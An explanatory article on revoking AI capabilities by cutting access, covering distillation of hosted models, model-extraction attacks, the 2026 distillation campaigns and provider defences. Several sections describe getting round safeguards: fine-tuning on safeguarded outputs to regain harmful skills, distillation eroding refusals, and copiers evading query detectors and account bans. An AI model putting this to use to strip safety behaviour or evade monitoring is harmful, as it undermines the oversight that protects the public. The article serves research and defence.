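# Revoking AI capabilities by withdrawing access to a component

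## What it means to revoke a capability

Many AI systems include parts that their users don't own. A company's software may send questions to a model on another firm's computers, search a licensed document collection, or build on a model that someone else trained and published. The owner of such a part, or a government with power over the owner, can sometimes take it back. Revoking a capability means taking the part back to end what it made possible. A capability here is a task that a system, or a person using it, can perform at a measured level. A component is the separable part that the capability draws on, and withdrawal means ending access to a component after it has been in use.

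Suppose an insurer uses an AI company's language model to decide which claims need a human adjuster. For a year it sends every claim to the model and saves the answers, then uses this record to train a much smaller model of its own. A few weeks later, the AI company closes the insurer's account. The insurer can no longer query the large model, but its claims software still runs on the small one, somewhat less accurately. The AI company has withdrawn a component. Whether it has also revoked the capability depends on how good the small model is and on what the insurer could have used if it had never had the account.

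Training a copy of a model on its recorded outputs is ordinary engineering. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a scheduling system for home-care agencies that decides whether to offer each open shift to each caregiver. The system uses GPT-5.4-nano, an OpenAI model, to make these decisions and records every one. Wang trained Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model, on 11,621 of those records. A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made which decision. With the results weighted to the full set of 880 test cases, the OpenAI model was right 86.6% of the time and the trained copy 88.8%. These figures come from replaying old cases and rest on one scheduler's judgement. The copy had not yet handled live traffic, and nobody had withdrawn access to the OpenAI model.

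### Components, and what outlives them

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output fits its examples, and running the model means using them to do arithmetic on the input text. Anyone with a copy of the file can run it and change it. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight"; the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* put such models at over half of the commercially available foundation models in April 2025. Others keep the file on their own machines and sell access through an API, an interface that receives requests and returns answers. Customers of these developers never hold the weights, so the provider can cut them off by refusing their next request. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, mostly use models through an API. According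 to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a typical agent sends its requests to a central cloud service, where one general model handles many kinds of request.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights for a particular task. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval store, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. This leaves the weights unchanged but lets the model use facts that were not in its training data. If the owner deletes a document from the store, the next search will not find it. A model may also call tools while it works, such as a calculator or a web search.

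A capability can depend on a hosted model, a set of weights, a retrieval store or a tool, and some of these are harder to withdraw than others. A provider can shut off a hosted model in an afternoon. To withdraw published weights, it would have to reach every copy, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, treats as impossible.

Even after a clean withdrawal, the user keeps whatever they made from the component while it was available. In distillation, the user trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), as the insurer did. A cache is a saved copy of earlier results, and it remains usable after their source is gone. A fine-tuned copy of someone else's weights keeps working wherever it is stored, whatever happens to the original. A learned heuristic is a rule, acquired in training, that approximates what a tool or search used to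 compute, so the model can more or less do without the call.

The same file can serve more than one of these routes. The insurer's saved answers are a cache until someone trains a model on them. As a cache, they are nearly useless to the insurer, because next month's claims will be new. A model trained on them can handle new claims. Wang's test cases were also new to the student model, since they came from batches kept out of the training set. How much a student model learns depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its maker can collect and how much computing power is available for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

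### Measuring what remains

Suppose the insurer scores its claims software out of 100. Without the hosted model it would have scored 20. With it, the score was 70, and after the account closed the small model reached 50. The retained share is the fraction of the component's performance gain that the former user still has:

retained share = (score after withdrawal − baseline) ÷ (score with the component − baseline)

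The baseline is the score the user would have had without ever having the component. For the insurer, the share is (50 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20), or 0.6. A share of 0 would mean that the insurer's score had fallen to the baseline, and a share of 1 would mean that the withdrawal had not lowered its score.

The formula has the same form as "performance gap recovered", a measure that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The gap is the difference between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. The measure is the fraction of that gap the strong model closes when trained only on the weak model's labels. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically closed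 about half the gap on language tasks. In a withdrawal the teacher is usually the stronger model, so the formula still applies, but these results don't show how much capability remains after an account is closed.

If a free model then appears that scores 45 on the same claims, a firm that never had the account can reach 45, so the baseline rises to 45. The insurer's small model still scores 50, but its retained share falls to (50 − 45) ÷ (70 − 45) = 0.2. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the withdrawal had worked rather well, even though the insurer has lost the same 20 of its 70 points as before.

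| Situation after withdrawal | Baseline | With component | After withdrawal | Retained share | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy, no substitute | 20 | 70 | 50 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Own copy, free substitute | 45 | 70 | 50 | 0.2 | 20 |
| No copy, free substitute | 45 | 70 | 45 | 0 | 25 |
| No copy, no substitute | 20 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

The rows differ in the balance of copying and substitution. Copying covers what the insurer took from the component, and substitution covers what it could have had anyway. Without a substitute, the copy adds 30 points. Once the free model exists, the copy adds only 5, because the free model would supply the other 25. A provider can use the retained share to judge whether its barriers against copying make any difference, while anyone worried about what the insurer can still do can use the figure of 50.

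Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had a substitute for OpenAI's models before it lost access to them. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, reported the next day that Cursor already shipped another model, Grok 4.5, built with SpaceXAI in July. If Cursor kept nothing of OpenAI's models, its retained share is zero, however well Grok 4.5 serves its users. The distinction between retaining a capability and replacing it can be less clear, though, because a third party may have distilled a free substitute from the withdrawn model, in which case that copying has raised the baseline.

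The baseline is also the hardest of the three scores to determine, because it describes something that did not happen. If the untrained Qwen3-8B, which scored 70.5% in Wang's tests, is what the scheduling company would otherwise have had, then the trained 8B model has a retained share of about 1.14. A smaller trained model, Qwen3-4B, scored 79.7% and has a share of about 0.57. A share above 1 means that the trained model outscored its teacher, GPT-5.4-nano, which was inconsistent. When Wang sent it 150 of the recorded prompts again, it repeated its earlier decision only 72.7% of the time. Wang had also dropped recorded rejections that lacked a proper justification, so the trained model learned from a cleaner set of decisions than the teacher had made.

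The untrained model may not be the right baseline, however. A company with no access to GPT-5.4-nano could have trained Qwen3-8B on its human schedulers' choices, which would probably have raised the baseline and reduced the retained share. The choice of score matters just as much. If the score is agreement with the recorded decisions instead of the scheduler's verdict, the untrained model gets 77.4% on the cases it answered, while the teacher gets 72.7% against its own record. The component's gain is then negative and the retained share is meaningless, so the measure is useful only where the component clearly helped.

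### Recovery cost and time

A score describes capability only at the time it is measured. The insurer may score 50 in the week after the closure and 65 half a year later, if it pays people to label claims and rents the hardware to train on them. A retained share should therefore be reported with the data, computing, money and time needed to regain what was lost. A government that wants to delay a rival by two years succeeds if the rival takes three years to reach a share of 0.9, but may well fail if the rival reaches 0.5 overnight.

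How hard it is to recover from a withdrawal depends largely on what the user did beforehand. Wang's training run was modest by the standards of the field, covering about a billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) in roughly three passes over the data. The valuable part was the record of decisions, which the scheduling company had gathered by running its product for 17 organisations. A company that had saved nothing would have to find another teacher model or pay people for the labels. It would still have what it had learned about its own task, which no provider can take back. For example, an early version of the scheduling system approved 2 of 49 caregivers in one pool, and a one-line change to the instructions raised that to 40.

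Running costs need not rise after a move. Wang estimates $0.19 to $0.38 per thousand decisions for the trained 8B model on fully used hardware, against $1.90 to $7.70 for the hosted one. But the move itself takes work. *Porting an LLM based Application from ChatGPT to an On-Premise Environment* (2025) describes a team that moved an application onto its own machines. They built a local API with the same format as the cloud one, but found that the small local model gave outdated or false information about their field. To fix this, they had a language model write questions and answers from their documents, then fine-tuned the small model on them. They lacked the hardware to fine-tune the larger local model, so a richer organisation might have recovered more of the original capability.

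The length of a withdrawal also affects whether recovery is worth attempting. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Moon (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that access would return on 1 July. A customer who needed more than those 19 days to build a replacement would have done better to wait. OpenAI, by contrast, gave Cursor 76 days' notice that its access would end permanently. That much notice spares users a sudden failure and lets them do much of the recovery while the component is still available.

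### One user, all users, or the model itself

Revoking a capability can mean stopping one customer from using it, as the insurer's provider wanted to do, stopping everyone, or removing it from the model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangerous models after release, lists all three among the measures a developer can take: blocking named users or groups, pulling the model from the market, or trying to remove a specific dangerous skill by further training. It describes such restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open-source models, whose developers no longer control access.

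OpenAI's notice to Cursor is a case of stopping one user. The models stay on sale to others, and the measure's success depends on what Cursor can do afterwards. Anthropic's shutdown in June stopped all customers, although the order behind it named only foreign nationals. Both models remained intact on Anthropic's machines, so the company could switch them back on. Judging that kind of shutdown would require the score of the former user who kept the most capability, because anyone with a good copy could publish it for everyone else to use.

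Legal language draws different distinctions. In the EU's AI Act, "withdrawal" covers measures to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, while disabling a system that organisations already have counts as a "recall" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Closing the insurer's account would therefore be nearer to a recall under the Act, though in ordinary speech the provider has withdrawn its service.

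Taking a capability out of the model means changing its weights, which is called unlearning. A model that no longer shows a skill may still have it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on a model's weights, from suppression, which targets the model's outputs. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, many developers of these methods settle for suppression because true removal often requires changing all of a model's weights, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the model's other abilities, and because complete erasure is hard to guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them.

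Even perfect removal would affect only the file the developer changed. The insurer's small model is a separate file, so it would keep sorting claims as before.

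## Copying a hosted model by training on its outputs

The insurer kept a working claims model because it had saved a year of answers and trained on them. Anyone who can query a hosted model can do the same by choosing queries, collecting the answers, training a second model (the student) on the pairs, and testing it on new cases. Only text leaves the provider's machines, and the copy consists of whatever the student can learn from that text.

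### From queries to a trained student

The queries determine what the student model can learn. An insurer can use its own claims as queries. A developer who wants broader skill needs more varied questions, which can come from public exams and question collections. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes one such project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

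The student learns more from some answers than from others. The collector can check answers to maths problems and discard the wrong ones, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher gives on average. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer, are more useful still because they contain the steps. The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce the kind that scored well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in this way.

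Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's text more probable. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let x be the query, yₜ the teacher's token at position t, and q the probability that the student gives to that token after reading the query and the teacher's earlier tokens. The loss on one answer is

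L(text) = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and training lowers its total over all the collected answers. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while a token at 0.1 adds 2.3, so most of the pressure falls where the student would have written something else. Nothing in this formula is peculiar to copying. Developers use the same loss to train models on text that people wrote.

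Text shows only the token that the teacher chose. Suppose the insurer's hosted model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refer" 0.4. The saved answer contains one of those words, and the insurer would need many near-identical claims to find out how close the decision was. Some APIs return probabilities along with the text, and a student can train on those directly. Writing p for the teacher's probabilities, the loss at each position becomes

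L(probabilities) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) ÷ q(v)]

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when student and teacher agree on all of them.

### What the probabilities are worth

APIs that reveal probabilities usually reveal only the top few. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out how much that leaves open. In their main case the API returns raw scores for the K likeliest tokens out of a vocabulary of V. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Each hidden token could have any score up to the lowest visible one, τ. If every hidden token sat at that ceiling, together they would hold a share of the probability equal to

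U = (V − K)e^τ ÷ (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

where Z is the sum of e^score over the visible tokens. If every hidden token were impossible, they would hold none. U is therefore the largest distance between two sets of teacher probabilities that both fit what the API showed. For a small Qwen model with 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary and 20 of them visible, U averaged 0.91. That is a worst case: the hidden tokens really held 0.18 on average, and an API that returns true probabilities instead of raw scores lets the customer work that out by subtraction.

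So a customer who sees only the top 20 may know rather little about the teacher's full distribution. But a former customer cares about skill, which the same experiments also measured. To make a teacher, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on school maths problems until its score rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on different kinds of output from the teacher, and did the same with a teacher for short programming tasks.

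| What the student learned from | Maths score | Retained share, maths | Retained share, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 4.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-ranked probabilities | 8.8% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| All probabilities | 26.9% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Written answers | 43.0% | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The student trained on plain text did far better than those trained on complete probabilities. The students in the middle rows were trained on the teacher's probabilities only for the text of the questions, which contains no worked solutions, while the last student was trained on 2,000 complete solutions. Hiding an API's probabilities therefore gives little protection against copying if the API still returns the answers, at least for maths of this kind.

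The share also depended on the choice of queries. It fell from 0.56 to 0.15 when the researchers collected full probabilities on general encyclopedia text instead of maths questions.

The figure of 0.96 is probably near the best a student can do, since teacher and student started from identical weights. Nie and colleagues do not settle how much skill would transfer between models of different families or sizes. The teacher had also learned its maths from a public collection of problems, so anyone could have trained a model in the same skill without the teacher. The experiment stands in for a case where the teacher's training data is private.

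A student's resemblance to its teacher is easy to measure but can badly overstate what a former user still has. On a held-out sample of general text, the student in the third row matched its teacher's probabilities almost perfectly, with 99% of the original divergence gone, but it had acquired little more than half of the maths ability.

### Recovering the parameters themselves

A student model behaves like its teacher but has different parameters. Parameter recovery tries to find the teacher's own parameters, which for simple models can be done with school algebra.

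Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues formalised the attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. If the API returns that probability, a customer can reverse the conversion to get a linear equation whose n + 1 unknowns are the weights and the constant. The customer can solve for all of them with n + 1 suitable queries. The researchers recovered logistic regressions this way from Amazon's commercial service. They also extracted decision trees from another service, BigML, by searching for the paths through each tree.

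A large language model has billions of parameters in many layers, and nobody has recovered all of them from its outputs. In 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer, as they describe in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The final layer of such a model multiplies an internal list of d numbers by a large matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. There may be a hundred thousand scores, but they can vary in only d independent directions. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can therefore calculate d, and then the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. The researchers extracted this layer from two older OpenAI models for under $20 in queries, and found that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found d for gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

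The method depended on an API option that let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens and read the resulting probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers alerted them.

A final layer can't answer queries on its own, so a customer who held one when the account closed would have kept none of the model's capability. The layer did reveal design information that OpenAI had not published. Training a model on another's outputs is a cruder way to copy it, but it leaves the former customer with a working model.

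### From borrowed style to borrowed skill

Early evidence suggested that models trained on a general assistant's outputs copied its style more than its abilities. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT-style conversation. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its factual knowledge. The retained share would have been high if measured by the raters' impressions, but it was close to zero on the tests.

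That study's findings allow for narrow copies. Student models improve on tasks that the examples cover heavily, which is consistent with Wang's scheduling model and the insurer's.

The case for broad copies grew stronger in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and six student models. DeepSeek made the students by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer. Nie and colleagues point out that this training did not require token probabilities. Although DeepSeek owned the teacher, R1, an outsider with the same text could therefore have trained the same students.

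The largest Qwen student has 32 billion parameters. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the ordinary chat version of the Qwen model the student came from, which can serve as the baseline. DeepSeek also supplied a rarer comparison, a version of the same Qwen model that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. The retained share can therefore be calculated against both the ordinary model and what its owner might have achieved independently.

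| Test | Ordinary model | Self-taught | Student | R1 | Share against ordinary | Share against self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 26.7% | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 84.0% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 49.0% | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 0.58 | 0.43 |

These shares are approximate because AIME has only 30 problems and the student was trained from the base Qwen model, not its chat version. Still, gains this large are hard to attribute to style. The student kept the largest share of R1's lead on competition maths, where method matters most, and a smaller share on graduate science, which also requires knowledge. This is consistent with the 2023 result that a modest number of examples can teach a method more readily than a large body of facts.

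The number of outputs needed can be small. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same 32B model on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google model, and its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. A provider that closes an account after the first few thousand good answers may be too late to prevent this kind of copying.

Better base models probably explain part of the change since 2023, and reasoning traces another part. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) reports an experiment that tested the effect of traces using a much more recent teacher. The Chinese outlet 新智元 describes the set-up in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Two student models started from the same base model. One learned from the exact reasoning of a teacher at the level of OpenAI's Astra models, and the other from what customers normally see, which is a summary of the reasoning plus the final answer.

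The student trained on the exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than the student trained on summaries. After both had a light round of reinforcement learning, the exact-trace student led only when the models could reason at greatest length, and the summary student scored slightly higher with smaller reasoning budgets. 新智元 reports which student scored higher but not the scores, so the share of capability retained can't be calculated from its report. The narrower gap still suggests that a former customer with spare computing power can make up for some of what the provider hid.

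### Skill without the safety training

A model trained on another model's outputs can gain harmful capabilities even if the teacher model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues trained open-weight models on harmless answers from a safeguarded model, then tested them on harmful tasks. The training closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and a stronger model without safeguards. The effect grew with the strength of the teacher and the amount of data.

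The 40% figure is rough. The AI grader that produced the scores agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs they compared, but it caught only about half of the errors the researchers had planted. The models were also fairly old by the time of publication. The safeguards had some effect, since training directly on harmful material worked better. But refusing a dangerous request does not necessarily withhold the skill behind it, because much of that skill is also used in harmless work. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own experiment, in which, according to 新智元, reasoning collected only from defensive security tasks also taught student models skills that apply to attacks.

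Refusals transfer poorly because the loss rewards the student for reproducing the text in its training set. If that text contains only helpful answers to harmless questions, the student isn't trained to refuse.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 answers that Meditron-7B, a medical model, gave to ordinary medical questions. This cost about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to both models and to the original LLaMA. An automatic classifier marked 86% of the trained LLaMA's replies as unsafe, compared with 66% of Meditron's and 46% of the original LLaMA's. On 5,000 machine-written requests, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48% respectively.

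On the larger test, which is more reliable, the student is clearly worse than the other two, though by much less than the headline result suggests. The comparison with the untrained model is more telling, because it shows that the student lost some of the caution it had before training as well as failing to pick up the teacher's.

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transferred while safety did not, but their evidence that skill transferred is weak. It consists of similarity scores between texts, with no test of medical knowledge. On one score the student resembled the teacher less than the untrained model did (0.42 against 0.50), and on another slightly more (0.35 against 0.32). The teacher's own results are also puzzling, because it gave a substantive reply to only 14% of the 50 requests, yet the classifier marked 66% of its replies as unsafe. The study is still decent evidence that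 cheap fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour (the student cost $12).

A provider that withdraws access out of concern about misuse ends only the version of the capability that came with refusals and monitoring. The copy that remains may be weaker, but it may also refuse less often.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Until 2026, most public evidence about copying came from laboratories copying their own models or small open ones. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic gave a detailed account accusing three Chinese competitors of copying Claude by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although the company does not sell Claude in China.

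| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

The three campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy human customer could plausibly reach. The developers bought access from resellers who ran large pools of accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at a time, and mixed the developers' requests with unrelated ones from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. In such a case, the provider can close thousands of accounts without cutting off the customer behind them.

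Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The haste makes sense because a model trained this way learns only from the outputs collected before access ends, and it doesn't improve when the original does. A developer that loses access may therefore keep most of the current capability but later fall behind if it has no other way to improve its model.

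In the summer, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and more in total than the three earlier campaigns combined.

OpenAI followed with its own account on 30 September, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort that began in the first week of July to extract reasoning the company hides from its customers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, only about four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The company attributed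 a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI. It published no evidence for this and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

On 8 September, between the Alibaba accusation and OpenAI's report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese developers. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

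### How much the accused companies gained

Two providers and three agencies describe large-scale collection in similar terms, so the claim that it took place is fairly well supported. Evidence of how much it improved the resulting models is limited.

The advisory makes the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It infers this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show effort rather than results, and gives no test scores to support it. It also lists GPT-5 among the models from which DeepSeek supposedly distilled R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after the original R1, so it could at most have helped with later versions.

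Anthropic makes a milder claim, that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and uses this argument to defend export controls it supports, which is a reason to want independent evidence. However, it has the traffic logs, which few of its critics have. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also regards distillation as a strategic weakness for the United States that helps China remain a fast follower.

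In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) uses Anthropic's own figures to question whether distillation drives progress. If it did, one would expect the heaviest user to be ahead, but DeepSeek is among the strongest Chinese developers and made only 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. Sokhansanj concludes that nobody knows how much distillation contributes, and that the US government should study the question before it makes new law.

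The call for a study seems right, but the argument from DeepSeek's small number of exchanges is weaker than it seems. Training on a thousand good traces nearly doubled a model's AIME score in Muennighoff's experiment, so 150,000 exchanges could improve a model substantially. In some of DeepSeek's exchanges, Claude graded answers, and grades can guide training without providing any text to copy. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models. Just Security notes that OpenAI had separately told a congressional committee about code that DeepSeek employees wrote to access American models. Sokhansanj also wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining hidden reasoning, but OpenAI's September report has since provided some.

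Settling the dispute would require training the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, and comparing the scores. Only the Chinese developers could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. The R1 table gives some idea of what the result might be. Reinforcement learning alone raised the Qwen model's scores substantially, and training on R1's traces raised them considerably more. But R1 and its students belonged to one company, and results from a 32B student are weak evidence about a developer's largest model.

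In November 2026 Reuters reported that the two sides still disagreed. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters noted that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller systems but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. In 2024 the researchers in Shanghai had warned that relying heavily on their own method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthrough.

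American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, and warned that some of the collection might amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official familiar with the exchange, the Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique in AI development. They were open to acting where it involved such theft, but made no concrete commitments.

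## Bans, hidden reasoning and altered outputs as barriers to copying

Closing an account stops further queries, but the customer keeps the answers already received and can train on them for years. A provider that wants to limit what a former customer keeps must therefore act before closing the account, and usually before it knows that it will want to.

A provider may have little time to stop copying. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score on competition maths with 1,000 reasoning traces. According to Anthropic's February report, the accounts that copied Claude averaged about 700 exchanges each, so two of them could have collected 1,000 answers, though an ordinary answer teaches less than a full trace. While the copier still has access, the provider can look for copying and cut it short, withhold the reasoning, or alter its answers so that a model trained on them learns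 less. It can also mark the answers, which doesn't weaken a copy but may help to identify one later.

### Catching the copying early

Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. Bans this fast can greatly reduce what an operator gets from each account. The operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba made about 640,000 exchanges a day through more than 25,000 accounts, or roughly 26 per account per day. At that rate, an account that lasts two hours yields about two answers. An operator could query faster, but each account would then look less like a person at work. The operator could also open new accounts, as the resellers behind the 2026 campaigns did whenever they lost one.

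A provider has to distinguish copying from ordinary use before it can ban anyone, and a single prompt is rarely enough to tell. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any analyst might send. The request becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Links between accounts can also reveal copying, as when DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

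These clues come from the scale of a campaign. The insurer in the earlier example would have produced none of them, because it spent a year sending its own claims through its own account.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested how much a provider can learn from the queries alone. Their benchmark covers six copying methods and ten defences, normally with 1,000 queries to the teacher, the model being copied. For the defence tests, the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the student began as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest method, SeqKD, the copier takes questions from a fixed pool and trains the student on the teacher's answers. About 80% of the pool consists of prompts that real people sent to chatbots, and the rest comes from public question sets. Another method, QEDKS, starts with three questions and expands on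 them with 498 questions from templates and 499 follow-ups.

Three detectors then examined the queries in batches of 50. Each was trained on ordinary traffic and flagged batches that differed from it.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch of machine-expanded questions and almost none of the questions from the pool. Liu and colleagues conclude that the detectors react to an unusual mix of queries, so a copier who asks natural questions mostly escapes them. The false-alarm figures are weak evidence because the researchers held back only four ordinary batches, and PRADA's 25% rate reflects a single false alarm. A real provider also sees payments, timing and network addresses, which should help it detect a network of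 accounts. This extra information may help little against one patient customer with a plausible business.

### Withholding the reasoning

A provider that can't identify copiers can still give every customer less to copy. The usual thing to withhold is the reasoning trace, which OpenAI replaces with a summary. How much this helps depends on how much worse a student model does with summaries. OpenAI measured this in an experiment in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the scores on two cybersecurity tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The largest reasoning budget was about 520,000 tokens, with output weighted in the count.

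| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, largest budget, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, largest budget, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, about 16,000 tokens, after | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest budget, reinforcement learning narrowed the exact-trace student's lead over the summary-trained student from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. Reinforcement learning also helped more than exact traces did, since a student given summaries and a light round of it beat a student given exact traces without any, by 26.2% to 20.3% on one test and 30.6% to 13.3% on the other.

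日本時事新聞 reports no scores for the base model or the teacher, so the retained share is unknown. On ExploitBench, the student trained on summaries gained at most 73% as much as the student trained on exact traces, and on SEC-bench Pro at most 80% as much. These maximums assume the base model scored zero, and any higher base score would lower the percentages.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. According to 许, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. How much of the gain summaries preserved depends heavily on the student's starting score, which is missing. Summaries would have given a student that started at 20% about 86% of the gain from full traces, but only 58% if it started at 60%.

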